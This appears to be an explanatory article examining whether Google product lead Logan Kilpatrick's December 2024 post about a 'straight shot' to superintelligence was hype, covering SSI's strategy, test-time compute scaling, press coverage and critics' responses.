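# Criticism of Logan Kilpatrick's posts about AGI and superintelligence as hype

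## Who is Logan Kilpatrick, and what did he post about superintelligence?

Logan Kilpatrick leads product for Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, the tools outside programmers use to access Google's AI models. On 30 December 2024, he wrote on the social network X that a "straight shot" to artificial superintelligence looked more likely every month. Business Insider reported on the post, other outlets picked it up, and it became part of a larger argument about whether people who work at AI companies hype their own field. Hype here means talk that raises expectations beyond what the evidence given supports, whether or not the speaker believes it. Much of the published criticism targets the staff of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or AI companies in general, and only some of it applies to Kilpatrick.

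Logan Kilpatrick worked on machine learning at Apple and lunar-rover software at NASA, and helped build the community around Julia, a programming language for scientific computing, according to AI Engineer's *Logan Kilpatrick*, a biography on the website of a conference for programmers who build with AI. He then led developer relations at OpenAI. People in developer relations support the outside programmers who depend on a company's technology by explaining it, responding to complaints and announcing what is new, mostly in public. In 2024 he moved to Google, where he was a senior product manager before becoming head of product for AI Studio, according to WordCamp US's *Logan Kilpatrick*.

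Google currently lists Kilpatrick under two titles. On its company blog he is "Product Lead, Google AI Studio and the Gemini API", and on a Google Cloud event page he is "Member of the Technical Staff", a title that AI companies give to people of very different seniority. He said on the podcast The Deep View that he leads the developer platform team, which is responsible for the Gemini API, AI Studio and Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. *Explaining AI Studio* (Rijo, 2026) describes AI Studio as a free web tool for testing Gemini models, building apps and getting API keys. An API key lets a programmer's own software send requests to Gemini.

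Kilpatrick is a prominent product manager, but he does not run Google's AI research. When he wrote the post, his team was not yet part of Google DeepMind, the division that develops the Gemini models. According to AI Engineer's write-up of a talk he gave at its 2025 World's Fair, AI Studio and the Gemini API moved into DeepMind earlier that year. He presumably saw Google's models before the public did, since his team had to get them ready for developers. That is an advantage over an outsider, but a much smaller one than a reader might imagine on hearing that somebody senior at Google had seen a path to superintelligence.

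Developers have a practical reason to read him closely, because he often tells them what they can use and when. Reporters read him because he is easy to find. The Deep View's host, Sabrina Ortiz, told him that his presence on X was so massive that she saw him there every day. Axios, in *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026), called X "the de facto AI town square", where a hint from an employee can set off days of guessing about the next model. The article describes rumours about Anthropic and OpenAI and does not mention Kilpatrick, but he posts to much the same audience.

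He is also an interested party. His job is to persuade developers to build on Gemini, and developers who expect AI to improve quickly have more reason to start now. Google gains from that expectation whether or not it is correct. Readers therefore have grounds to discount his enthusiasm, though this does not show that he was insincere. The post was also a rather odd advertisement, since it praised another company's strategy, which had no place for a product like AI Studio.

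### The post of 30 December 2024

In the post, which Windows Central reproduced in *Google AI Studio boss says AGI will "look a lot like a product release"*, Kilpatrick wrote that a "straight shot" to ASI seemed "more and more probable by the month" and ended with the words "this is what Ilya saw". He gave no figures or date, but he explained his view in follow-up posts, pointing to the success of scaling test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering rather than during training.

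Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people in all or nearly all fields. It is a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most cognitive tasks. Kilpatrick's original post did not use the term AGI. He introduced it later, and several reports then treated AGI and ASI as the same thing.

Neither AGI nor ASI has an agreed test. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article, that AGI began as a term in technical papers and that its meaning "has slipped". In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man named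 a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. If people in the industry can disagree about whether AGI already exists, it will be even harder to determine exactly what a forecast about ASI means.

A "straight shot" means building superintelligence directly, without releasing products or models along the way. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic usually release a model, sell access to it, learn from how people use it, and put the money and lessons into the next one. A company taking the straight shot goes without that revenue and feedback, and depends on investors who are willing to wait until the final system works.

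The phrase comes from Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), and "what Ilya saw" refers to SSI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had earlier co-founded OpenAI and served as its chief scientist. In November 2023, he and other members of OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job within days. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Many people online speculated instead that Sutskever had seen an alarming breakthrough inside the company, and "What did Ilya see?" became a running joke. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded SSI in June with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that the company's only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, and that it would sell nothing before then, so that product cycles and commercial pressure would not distract from the work.

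In his last five words, Kilpatrick answers the old joke: Sutskever saw that the direct route could work. Readers who knew the background would recognize a quip about a business strategy SSI had announced six months earlier, but those who knew only the joke could easily take it as a hint at something secret. Much of the later disagreement about the post stems from this ambiguity.

The first half has a different weakness. "More and more probable" shows that his estimate was rising, but not how high it was. Someone whose estimate had gone from one per cent to two and then three could honestly write the sentence, and so could someone whose estimate had just passed ninety. Without a number or a date, hardly any later event could show it to be wrong.

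### The weeks around the post

The post drew much of its attention because of its timing. Ten days earlier, on 20 December 2024, OpenAI had announced o3, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorised solutions, o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the test's spending limit and 87.5 per cent when OpenAI let it use far more computing power per puzzle. This was a striking example of a model doing better by using more computation while answering. Google also had a stake in the method. On 19 December it had added an experimental reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, to AI Studio, Kilpatrick's product.

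Others soon made similar posts. In early January, the OpenAI researcher Stephen McAleer posted that he rather missed doing AI research before they knew how to create superintelligence. On 4 January, Altman posted what he called a six-word story, reprinted in the newsletter The Current: "near the singularity; unclear which side". (The singularity is a supposed point at which technological progress becomes too fast for people to follow.) By the middle of the month, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *AI #99*, an issue of a weekly survey of AI news, that "a lot of people at top labs do keep predicting imminent ASI".

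Altman then tried to lower expectations. Fortune (2025) reported that on 20 January he complained that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and denied that OpenAI had built AGI or would deploy it the next month. He was answering rumours about his own company, and his complaint did not apply to Kilpatrick, who had by then worked at Google for months. But anyone who saw these posts in one timeline, within three weeks of each other, could understandably have thought they shared a message. Kilpatrick posted before the other two, and he was the only one of the three who did not work at OpenAI.

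### How the press retold it

Business Insider covered the post the next day, 31 December. According to its headline, a "top Google product leader" believes that a "straight shot" to superintelligence could come from "a new approach to AI". The "could" fairly reflects Kilpatrick's hedge, but the headline omits Sutskever and the fact that the approach was SSI's. Someone who read only the headline would probably have assumed the new approach was Google's.

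Aggregators changed the story further as they shortened it. Best of AI (2024) correctly calls him "product manager for Google's AI Studio", but says the direct approach bypasses "intermediate milestones" such as AGI. SSI proposed to skip products and releases, and a system on its way to superintelligence would still pass through the human level whether or not anyone sold it at that point. Kilpatrick wrote in his follow-up that "we are still going to get AGI". *Google Exec* (2025), a blog post of 14 January, repeats the claim about milestones and says he expressed "his support" for the new approach, though he had only given an opinion on its chances.

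Windows Central based its headline on Kilpatrick's follow-up, in which he wrote that AGI would "look a lot like a product release". This was his most deflationary remark in the exchange, and the headline paired it with Altman's prediction that AGI would pass with surprisingly little effect on society. The line beneath the headline said that superintelligence "might be" a straight shot. Windows Central's headline gave the impression that Kilpatrick expected AGI to be something of an anticlimax, while Business Insider's gave the impression that he saw a short road to superintelligence, and he had written both things. Windows Central also printed the original post and a long excerpt from the follow-up, so its readers could check the headline against his words.

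Several outlets made Kilpatrick sound more senior than he was. Windows Central called him a "boss" in its headline, but a "product manager" and then a "Google executive" further down. The Lifeboat Foundation (2024), which reposted the Business Insider headline, introduced him as "a Google AI product chief", and the blog post of 14 January used "Google Exec". Some of this is ordinary headline shorthand, and "AI Studio boss" is fairly accurate for the man who heads the product. News Minimalist's *Google AI leader sees new path to superintelligence through scaling compute* is more misleading, because "Google AI leader" suggests that he directs the company's AI research. According to the text below the headline, he had run developer relations at OpenAI and had joined Google only that year. News Minimalist, which scores stories for significance, placed this one in the top 2.7 per cent of the 31,327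 articles it had analysed that day. That is a high ranking for a story that began as a product manager's remark on X, and the inflated job title probably helped readers accept it.

### Has he made a habit of it?

Critics of AI-company staff often accuse them of vagueposting, which means posting a short, cryptic hint that suggests important knowledge without making a claim anyone can check. Kilpatrick's December post partly fits that description. "This is what Ilya saw" is cryptic, but the first half of the post loosely states a view, and Kilpatrick later explained himself publicly.

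Kilpatrick posts teasers. On 18 February 2026, he posted only the word "Gemini", according to VibeCodeHQ's *Late Night Rumor Roundup*. The post drew 184,000 views and 302 comments within a few hours. Gemini 3.1 followed almost immediately, and VibeCodeHQ found that all the hints and leaks it had collected about the model that night were correct.

A teaser of this sort is marketing, and people may find it tiresome, but it concerns an existing product that the public will be able to try within days. If nothing appears, everyone can see that the hint was empty. A hint about superintelligence has no such release date, so the February post should not count as evidence that Kilpatrick habitually drops dark hints about AGI. Apart from product teasers, the press coverage of him documents one cryptic post about superintelligence, from 30 December 2024, which is very little evidence of a habit.

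## What did Kilpatrick say he meant?

Within about a day, Kilpatrick explained that his cryptic post was about SSI's business plan. He had expected the plan to fail, but the recent progress of reasoning models had made him less sure.

In his original objection, quoted by Windows Central, Kilpatrick said he had expected the straight shot to fail because a company that gets "the flywheel spinning" with its models and products gains "a real moat", an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. The flywheel is a cycle in which each release brings in customers, whose money and complaints help improve the next release, which brings in more customers. With nothing to sell, SSI would have neither this cycle nor the advantage it creates.

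Many people doubted SSI for similar reasons. Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence*, written in the month the company launched, noted that investors would have to cover all its costs and argued that nobody could raise $100 billion without a product roadmap. It inferred that Sutskever expected to build AGI for much less, perhaps $10 billion, and superintelligence soon after. SSI had raised $3 billion by November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

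What changed Kilpatrick's mind, he said, was the success of scaling test-time compute.

### How test-time compute works

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each one. If it has to answer at once, it can do very little computation. If it first writes several pages of reasoning, it can do far more, build on its intermediate results, and catch some of its own mistakes.

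A model asked how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 5 might say 21 if it answers immediately. That is the number of ways to split 5 among three digits, but it includes 014 and 023, which are not three-digit numbers. A model that can work through the problem first can count by first digit. Five of the numbers begin with 1, four with 2, three with 3, two with 4 and one with 5, so the answer is 15.

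Developers can also use the extra computation for many separate attempts. Suppose a model solves some harder problem in 30 per cent of its attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. The developer then has to find the right one. If the task is to write a program, the developer can run tests on each attempt. Without such a check, the developer can take the most common answer, which works unless the model keeps making the same mistake.

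OpenAI had published encouraging measurements in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. On the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, using about a hundred times more computation at answer time raised the model's score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. OpenAI plotted the computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount by the same factor. The first tenfold increase raised the score by about thirty points. The second raised it by about thirty more, but required ten times as much additional computation as the first.

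A second chart showed the score rising with the computation OpenAI had spent on training the model to reason. This line was about half as steep as the first chart's. If it continued, the improvement that took a hundredfold increase in computation at answer time would take roughly a ten-thousandfold increase in this kind of training. The method understandably impressed people in the industry, particularly at a time when, according to press reports noted by Windows Central, the leading companies were short of good training text and struggling to build better models.

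### From longer reasoning to a straight shot

Kilpatrick's conclusion went far beyond his evidence. There is good evidence that models do better when they reason for longer. But for this to lead to superintelligence, the improvement would have to continue well past the range anyone had measured, at an affordable price, and extend to nearly every field.

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. Every AIME problem has a single whole number as its answer, so a computer can mark thousands of attempts in a moment. Nobody can mark a business plan or a diplomatic strategy that way. More attempts also help only if the model has some chance of finding the answer. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer.

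Even if all of this works out, SSI's plan isn't necessarily a good one, because companies that sell products can use test-time compute too. OpenAI developed o1 and o3 while running ChatGPT, and Google was testing its own reasoning model in AI Studio. Their success wouldn't obviously make it more likely that a company can do without products.

The best answer to Kilpatrick's old objection is that computation can replace some of what a company learns from its customers. A reasoning model can produce many worked solutions, a checking program can discard the wrong ones, and the developer can train the next model on the rest. If that goes far enough, customer feedback matters less and the flywheel loses some of its value. But this answers only half of the objection, because the flywheel also brings in money, and a company that relies on enormous amounts of computation to advance needs more money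 than before.

Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, lists four routes from AGI to superintelligence in *What comes after AGI?* (2026): larger models with more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among AI agents, and AI that improves itself. Kilpatrick bet on the first, scaling, so his bet was not eccentric, but researchers also see other routes.

He was also guessing about Sutskever. SSI's launch statement, reproduced in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI co-founder starts new company to build ‘safe superintelligence’*, promised "one goal and one product" and did not mention test-time compute. In November 2025, Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said another age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*. Sutskever may have thought differently when he founded SSI, but the remark fits poorly with the idea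 that he "saw" that scaling would be enough.

### AGI as a product release

In the follow-up, Kilpatrick also wrote that the consensus four years earlier had been that AGI would be an "inflection point moment in history". He now expected AGI to look like a product release, with "many iterations and similar options in the market" soon afterwards. He thought this was "likely the best outcome for humanity" and said he was happy about it.

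He gave no reason for calling it the best outcome. Presumably he meant that no single company would control AGI, and that people would have time to adjust as one version followed another. A straight shot, at least as SSI first planned it, offers neither benefit. Kilpatrick was therefore pleased that AGI would arrive through open competition, but thought it increasingly likely that superintelligence could arrive without that competition. A person can consistently think something probable without wanting it, but his preference makes the posts hard to read as an endorsement of SSI.

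Sutskever later described a less abrupt plan. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* reports him as saying that even a straight shot would involve gradual deployment (*Highlights* comes from the same interview). SSI was also considering a product after all, partly because superintelligence might take a long time. If so, the two routes differ less than Kilpatrick's posts suggested.

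His forecast about AGI also weakens his old objection to SSI, though he may not have intended this. If several companies can offer something similar soon after the first release, the first company doesn't have much of a moat. It might keep its customers out of habit, but it would lose its technical lead.

Kilpatrick's follow-up contradicts the idea that a straight shot bypasses AGI, and that idea predated his post. In June 2024, Tom's Guide described SSI as the first AI lab to "skip" AGI.

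### Was the follow-up a reply to critics?

Kilpatrick explained the post within about a day. Business Insider's report is dated 31 December, the day after the post, and Best of AI's summary of that report includes both test-time compute and the comparison with a product release. The press reports do not give the times of the individual posts, so it is unclear whether he wrote the explanation straight away or only after people began asking what he meant.

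If Kilpatrick wrote all the posts in one sitting, the first was the opening line of a short argument and became cryptic only when people shared it alone. If he waited for reactions before writing the rest, he posted a mysterious hint and then explained it. Either way, anyone who looked at his account on New Year's Eve could find out what he meant, which is unusual for a vaguepost.

Kilpatrick was explaining a forecast, not replying to the charge of hype. The passages that the press quoted do not mention any critic or defend anyone's honesty. They also came before the January posts by OpenAI staff and Altman's complaint about hype on Twitter, so Kilpatrick cannot have been responding to the argument that those posts set off. His explanation made the post easier to understand but not much easier to test, because he still gave no probability or date.

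### What he said in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Kilpatrick said that AGI would be achieved by a product and not necessarily by a model. This partly restates his December follow-up, which described what the arrival of AGI would look like, but it makes a stronger claim about what AGI would consist of. A model might need memory, tools and a good deal of ordinary software around it before it counted as AGI. One would expect a head of product to believe this. The remark is hard to reconcile with the straight shot to superintelligence, because if the product supplies part of the intelligence, a company that avoids products gives up that part as well as revenue.

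A July post covered only the next six months. A forecast that short has little bearing on whether a company can reach superintelligence without selling anything, so it neither supports nor contradicts the December post.

He returned to superintelligence in 2026, in *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, a podcast interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, recorded just after Google's annual developer conference. The host, Sonya Huang, reminded him that he had once described a system that could build anything with code, better than any human competitor, as narrow superintelligence, and asked whether we had reached that point. He replied that coding was now so good that "it does kind of feel like narrow superintelligence", though he added that this depended on how one measured it.

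He expected other fields to follow, starting with those where a computer or a person can readily verify the results, and he named mathematics, finance and perhaps science. The result would be "jagged superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds people in some fields and not in others. In its introduction to the episode, Sequoia Capital wrote that he argues this will arrive "well before AGI". He was less definite himself, saying that "we're going to get a bunch of those before we've solved" and then breaking off to look for a better phrase. The sentence most naturally ends with "AGI", but Sequoia added the word "well".

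The apparent conflict with the usual order, in which AGI comes before superintelligence, is mostly a matter of wording. A system that is superhuman only at programming does not count as ASI, however good it is, so the 2026 statement cannot confirm the 2024 forecast. Its claim is narrower and more plausible because it limits the fastest progress to the fields where the evidence for test-time compute was strongest. In 2024, Kilpatrick predicted superintelligence in general based on success in such fields, without mentioning the difference.

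He was fairly careful about self-improvement too. Huang asked whether good coding agents would speed up AI research, which would then produce better agents. He said that seemed obvious to him, "but maybe I've drank too much Kool-Aid". He saw clear signs of acceleration in products, where his own team and others at Google were building apps faster, but the signs in model development were still early. People still made the decisions about large training runs, because nobody wants to commit 10,000 of Google's AI chips to a pointless job by accident.

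The interview also blurs the distinction he had drawn in June 2025 between products and models. He said that two years earlier a model was just a set of weights, the numbers that training produces, but that by 2026 the word covered a whole system that could search the web, run code and carry out long tasks. He expected models to absorb much of the surrounding software within twelve months. If he is right, whether a product or a model achieves AGI will depend largely on where one draws the line between them.

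### Has he answered the charge of hype?

Kilpatrick does not seem to have responded publicly to the accusation that his superintelligence post was hype. No interview or article records a response, though he posts so often that a brief reply on X could easily have been missed.

The closest he has come is an exchange about video games with Huang, who did not ask about the straight shot. Huang read out a post from October 2025 predicting that everyone would be able to "vibe code" games, or make them by describing them to an AI, by the end of that year. Kilpatrick joked that he should set his old posts to delete automatically. Asked whether the prediction had come true, he said "It feels close", excluded big-budget games, and explained what was still missing, such as a reliable way to generate the artwork. When Huang asked how soon a stranger with a good idea could make a really fun game this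 way, he wanted to say the year of their conversation. The answer was good-humoured and rather easy, since he moved the date without quite saying he had missed it.

In the same interview, he volunteered a doubt about the industry's attention to AGI. He said building AGI was "super important", but that it would be "a bad trade-off" if it led people to overlook how useful AI already was. He did not say that he or anyone else had promised too much.

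## Why do critics call such posts hype, and what is the reply?

Criticism that names Kilpatrick is hard to find. Windows Central's report on his post quoted no critics. Zvi Mowshowitz discussed AI hype in two of his weekly surveys that January without mentioning Kilpatrick. People may well have mocked the post in replies on X, but the press seldom covers such replies. The critics cited below were writing about OpenAI, the heads of AI companies or Silicon Valley in general, and some of their charges fit Kilpatrick much better than others.

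One response that did name Kilpatrick was friendly. Marketing AI Institute's *Silicon Valley's Top AI Leaders Are Starting to Talk About Superintelligence* lists his post first in "a flood of ASI signals", ahead of posts by Altman and McAleer. The article concludes that it is wise to pay attention when "respected AI minds at Google, OpenAI, and new labs like SSI" agree that superintelligence is near.

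That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The article's only recent source from Google is Kilpatrick, and he was giving his opinion of SSI's plan, so Google and SSI hardly count as two independent sources. SSI exists because of its belief in superintelligence. Critics of hype worry about this kind of reading, in which a product manager's quip about another company is taken as evidence of an industry consensus.

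### Who created the hype?

The main dispute that month was about OpenAI. On 20 January 2025, Altman complained that hype on Twitter was out of control and told fans to cut their expectations by "100x" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). Some of those fans had taken teasers by OpenAI employees as a sign that the company had built AGI. Gwern Branwen, an outside writer on AI, had added to the rumours with a post speculating that OpenAI might have "broken out", meaning that its models were close to improving themselves and that a successor to o3 could automate AI research.

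Chubby, an X user enthusiastic about AI, found Altman's complaint insulting and wrote a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #101*, his survey for the last week of January. Chubby reminded Altman that he had posted cryptic photographs of strawberries before OpenAI released o1, whose code name was Strawberry, and had recently written "a haiku about the coming singularity", presumably the six-word story. Altman had also written that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away and that the path to AGI was clear, and his employees were publicly discussing how to control an "enslaved god". Chubby concluded that the hype came from the head of the company, not from the community.

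Some items on Chubby's list are better evidence of hype than others. The strawberries were a tease, but the "few thousand days" prediction came from an essay Altman published under his own name, which warned that it might take longer. The remark about "Godlike" power came from the White House national security adviser. Altman was denying a specific claim he had never made, that OpenAI had built AGI and would deploy it the next month. OpenAI's leaders and staff had encouraged their followers to expect something enormous, but the followers came up with the date themselves.

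Mowshowitz mostly sided with Chubby. He did not object to Altman's correction, though he thought Altman could have worded it better. But he wrote that "the need for it reflects the problem", which seems right. A chief executive who has to tell the public that he has not built AGI and will not release it in a few weeks has lost control of how people interpret him. Altman could have prevented some of the misunderstanding by writing plainly from the start.

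The charge of blaming the public does not fit Kilpatrick. He explained his post within about a day, and in his reported remarks he never accuses readers of getting carried away.

### Are they just selling something?

Critics have long accused AI companies of describing AI as enormously powerful because it is good for business. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the academic researcher Yoshua Bengio repeated their warnings about AI. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #101* that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, "all but accused them of lying to further their business interests". He suggested that LeCun might be familiar with the practice himself, since Meta was selling AI too. The accusation also fits Bengio poorly, because he was not running an AI company.

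LeCun made a better point about Amodei, who had told him that AI's benefits and risks were of roughly the same order of magnitude. LeCun asked why Amodei kept working on AI if he really believed that. Mowshowitz called this "a very good question" and supposed Amodei would answer that others would build it anyway. That answer may be sincere, but someone who only wanted to stay in business would say the same thing, so it can't show whether Amodei believes what he told LeCun.

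*What's going on with OpenAI's messaging*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that commercial pressure requires OpenAI to tell some people that its technology will dominate the world economy and outperform humans at everything, including military work, and to tell others that it is no threat. On this account, a company may need to both exaggerate the power of its technology and play down the consequences, sometimes in a single statement.

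The technology critic Jathan Sadowski went further in a Futurism essay that Mowshowitz discussed in *AI #99*. He compared AI to Tinkerbell, the fairy in *Peter Pan* who lives only as long as children believe in her. He argued that AI exists because the public keeps putting its "psychic energy" into the dreams of corporations, billionaires and venture capitalists. Mowshowitz called the essay bait and quoted a reader who complained that sceptics had moved from pedantic objections to "total denial".

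The comparison fails as an account of the technology, because a model's score on a mathematics test does not depend on whether anybody believes in it. It describes the investment much better. Investors had to fund SSI on faith, since it had nothing to sell, and even Marketing AI Institute, which took the superintelligence posts seriously, observed that the conversation itself was changing where billions of dollars went. A forecast can attract investment that helps make it true, but the investment does not guarantee that the forecast is right.

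Mowshowitz's general reply, also in *AI #99*, is that people at the leading AI companies "believe their own hype". He was very confident that they meant what they said about future AI and its dangers, though he called them biased sources and thought it very reasonable to believe that they were wrong.

Sincerity is a good answer to an accusation of lying, but it does less to make the forecasts credible. AI companies tend to attract people who already expect AI to transform the world, and they work with others who expect the same. These companies would have many sincere believers even if the belief were mistaken, and sincere believers are better than cynics at selling.

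Kilpatrick had products to sell, but his post about SSI did not promote them very well. His 2026 forecast that models would absorb agent harnesses, the software built around them, was more convenient for Google because it implied that start-ups were wasting their effort on building harnesses. Google had meanwhile built its own harness, Antigravity, which Sequoia Capital describes as the "connective tissue" between Google's search engine, Gemini app, cloud business and AI Studio. Kilpatrick may well be right about harnesses, but a start-up that believed him would have a reason to stop competing with Google, so his commercial interest matters more in that forecast than in the SSI post.

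### Do they know something we don't?

Hints of secret knowledge annoy critics more than open enthusiasm does, because outsiders can't check them. MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?*, part of a series on conspiracy theories, compares waiting for AGI to waiting for the "storm" promised by Q, the anonymous figure behind QAnon. It reports that people in Silicon Valley discuss AGI "in mystical terms", and Sutskever is said to have led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at OpenAI team meetings.

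Kilpatrick borrowed this way of talking when he wrote "this is what Ilya saw," which presents Sutskever as the man who has seen the truth, though Kilpatrick was probably just joking.

In *AI #99*, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's staff were claiming to know how to build superintelligence and to be on a path to doing so soon, not suggesting that OpenAI already had it. He wrote that readers could decide how far to believe them. He was also confident that the staff had "important information that you and I do not have".

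This clears up what the staff meant, but it rather confirms the critics' complaint. If the important information is private, outsiders can judge the claim only by the people making it. Branwen tried to do so, and attributed the "almost euphorically" optimistic mood of OpenAI's employees to the improvement from GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to o3. That was a reasonable guess, but the o3 results were public, and the employees' mood added very little to that evidence.

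Excited posts from AI researchers are weak evidence of a breakthrough if the researchers also post excitedly about ordinary progress. Suppose, for illustration, that they would do so 80 per cent of the time after a historic breakthrough and 60 per cent of the time after an ordinary run of good results. A reader who thought the two equally likely, and then saw excited posts, should raise the chance of a breakthrough from 50 per cent to only about 57. The posts would be far better evidence if the researchers were usually quiet. Ten such posts are also weaker evidence than ten independent ones, because people who work together and read one another on X tend to get excited at the same time.

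For Kilpatrick the case is weaker still. He worked outside Google's research division and had no evident way of knowing what Sutskever had seen.

### Terms that nobody pins down

Some sceptics object to the vocabulary itself. Sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender present a podcast that criticises AI hype. Hanna and Bender (2025) criticised OpenAI in an episode recorded on 13 January 2025. They discussed o3 and Altman's blog post "Reflections", and Hanna referred to "the mythical human like thinking of AGI". If AGI is a myth, a test score cannot bring anyone closer to it.

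*AI-pilling for Fun and Profit*, a blog post about a book on AI, criticizes the book's author for writing at length about human intelligence without saying what it is or how to measure it, which the blogger calls "a classic hype technique". This vagueness lets readers fill the gap with their own assumptions, and lets the author switch between popular meanings without admitting it.

Kilpatrick defined neither AGI nor ASI, although he could have used a scale that Google DeepMind had published. The scale has five levels of AI, and at the top level, superintelligence, a system outperforms every human at any task. That definition is demanding and a bit crude, but under it, outperforming most programmers is not enough to make a system superintelligent.

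An OpenAI employee showed in late 2024 that a bold post can define its terms. Windows Central reported that he wrote that, in his opinion, the company had already achieved AGI, by which he meant a system "better than most humans at most tasks", not one better than any human at any task. Many people would dispute both his definition and his claim that o1 met it, but his post made clear what he was claiming.

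Sceptics can be vague too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI industry critic, published a list of predictions for the end of 2025. Mowshowitz complained that many of them took the form "X will continue to haunt generative AI", with no indication of how much. Other predictions on the list would fail only if AI cleared a very high bar, such as replacing at least 10 per cent of the workforce. A prediction that a flaw will persist to some degree is about as hard to prove wrong as a prediction that superintelligence is becoming more probable.

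### A forecast or a product claim?

Mowshowitz advised taking AI companies at their word, except when they make claims about their own products, which he called "always empty hype until proven otherwise". Kilpatrick is a product leader, so one might expect his post to fall under this exception.

The exception doesn't apply, because Mowshowitz sorted claims by their subject, not by the speaker's job. Kilpatrick's forecast was about AI in general and the prospects of a company he did not work for. If he had written that Gemini was on a straight shot to superintelligence, the exception would apply.

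Kilpatrick's evidence, however, was the success of test-time compute, and Google had put its own test-time-compute model, Flash Thinking, into AI Studio eleven days earlier. A reader persuaded that this method leads to superintelligence would take more interest in the new model. Kilpatrick did not make that connection in the remarks the press quoted, and it would be unfair to call the post a disguised advertisement. But his forecast and his product depended on the same technique, so he had reason to think well of it.

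So the post is the kind of forecast that Mowshowitz wanted readers to take seriously, on the grounds that lab staff are sincere and well informed. There is no particular reason to doubt Kilpatrick's sincerity, but his job probably gave him little inside knowledge of how to build superintelligence.

### Three posts compared

A post about superintelligence can inform people even if it turns out to be wrong, as long as they can tell what the writer means and why he believes it. Kilpatrick's two statements and Altman's six-word story ("near the singularity; unclear which side") differ a good deal in how clear they make this.

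| | Kilpatrick's first post | Kilpatrick's follow-up | Altman's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines its terms? | No | Explains the straight shot, but not AGI or ASI | No |
| Gives a mechanism? | No | Yes, scaling test-time compute | No |
| Cites evidence? | No, only an allusion to Sutskever | Mentions the method's success, without figures | No |
| Sets a date? | No | No | No |
| Could be shown false? | Hardly | In part | No |

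Kilpatrick's prediction about AGI in the follow-up could be proven wrong. He expected several similar systems to reach the market soon after the first, so he would be wrong if one company had AGI and its competitors took many years to catch up, though people would still have to agree on what counted as AGI. His forecast about the straight shot can't be proven wrong in the same way because he gave no probability.

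Altman's story has the least content of the three. "Unclear which side" allows for the singularity being in the future or already in the past, so only "near" commits him to anything. Still, *Watch "Sam Altman's STUNNING New Statement 'EVERYTHING is About to Change'"* (2025), a blog's summary of a video by the YouTuber Wes Roth, says the story conveys the uncertainty and excitement of rapid progress and alludes to the idea that we live in a computer simulation. Altman did present it as a story, though, and people don't expect a story to cite evidence. He was also the head of the company whose plans people were trying to guess.

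A short post on X can include detail, although lack of room is the usual excuse for posts like Kilpatrick's. On 17 January Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, complained there of "vague AI hype" and wrote that there were good reasons for optimism but "plenty of unsolved research problems". According to Nolan, he considered o1 a new way of scaling AI but added that OpenAI was at an early stage with it and had not achieved superintelligence. Brown gave no date either, but he made clear roughly where he thought the work stood.

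Kilpatrick could have added a similar caution about test-time compute. That same month, the interviewer Chris Barber asked Branwen and several AI researchers whether scaling reasoning models would lead to superhuman reasoning. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #101* that they expected the gains to carry over partly to other fields, and mostly agreed that nobody would know how far until someone tried.

Researchers at his own company have since treated the subject more carefully. Genewein's 2026 account of what might follow AGI separates four routes to superintelligence, so a reader can ask whether each is progressing or has stalled. It would be silly to demand this of a post on X, but "more and more probable by the month" doesn't name any route whose progress a reader could ask about.

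### What the casual tone leaves out

Sceptics complain that AI companies make superintelligence sound too close, while people worried about AI safety often complain that the companies make it sound too pleasant. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. Mowshowitz replied in *Thanks For the Memos*. He thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts and did not call the essay hype, but objected that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine, "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine".

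Mowshowitz had been harsher about the plan behind Kilpatrick's post. When Sutskever launched SSI in June 2024, Mowshowitz accused him in *AI #69* of doing "The Worst Possible Thing", with the best of intentions, by founding another company to build superintelligence. He allowed that having no products might be an improvement, but wrote that Sutskever had revealed nothing meaningful about how he would make the system safe.

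Neither criticism mentions Kilpatrick, but the second is relevant to him. Sutskever had at least presented the straight shot as a way to protect safety work from commercial pressure. In the remarks that Windows Central quoted, Kilpatrick discussed it only as a business strategy. Anyone who shares Mowshowitz's view would think Kilpatrick had left out the main question, which is how to make the result safe. If nobody had answered that question and the straight shot was becoming more probable, they would think he was joking about bad news.

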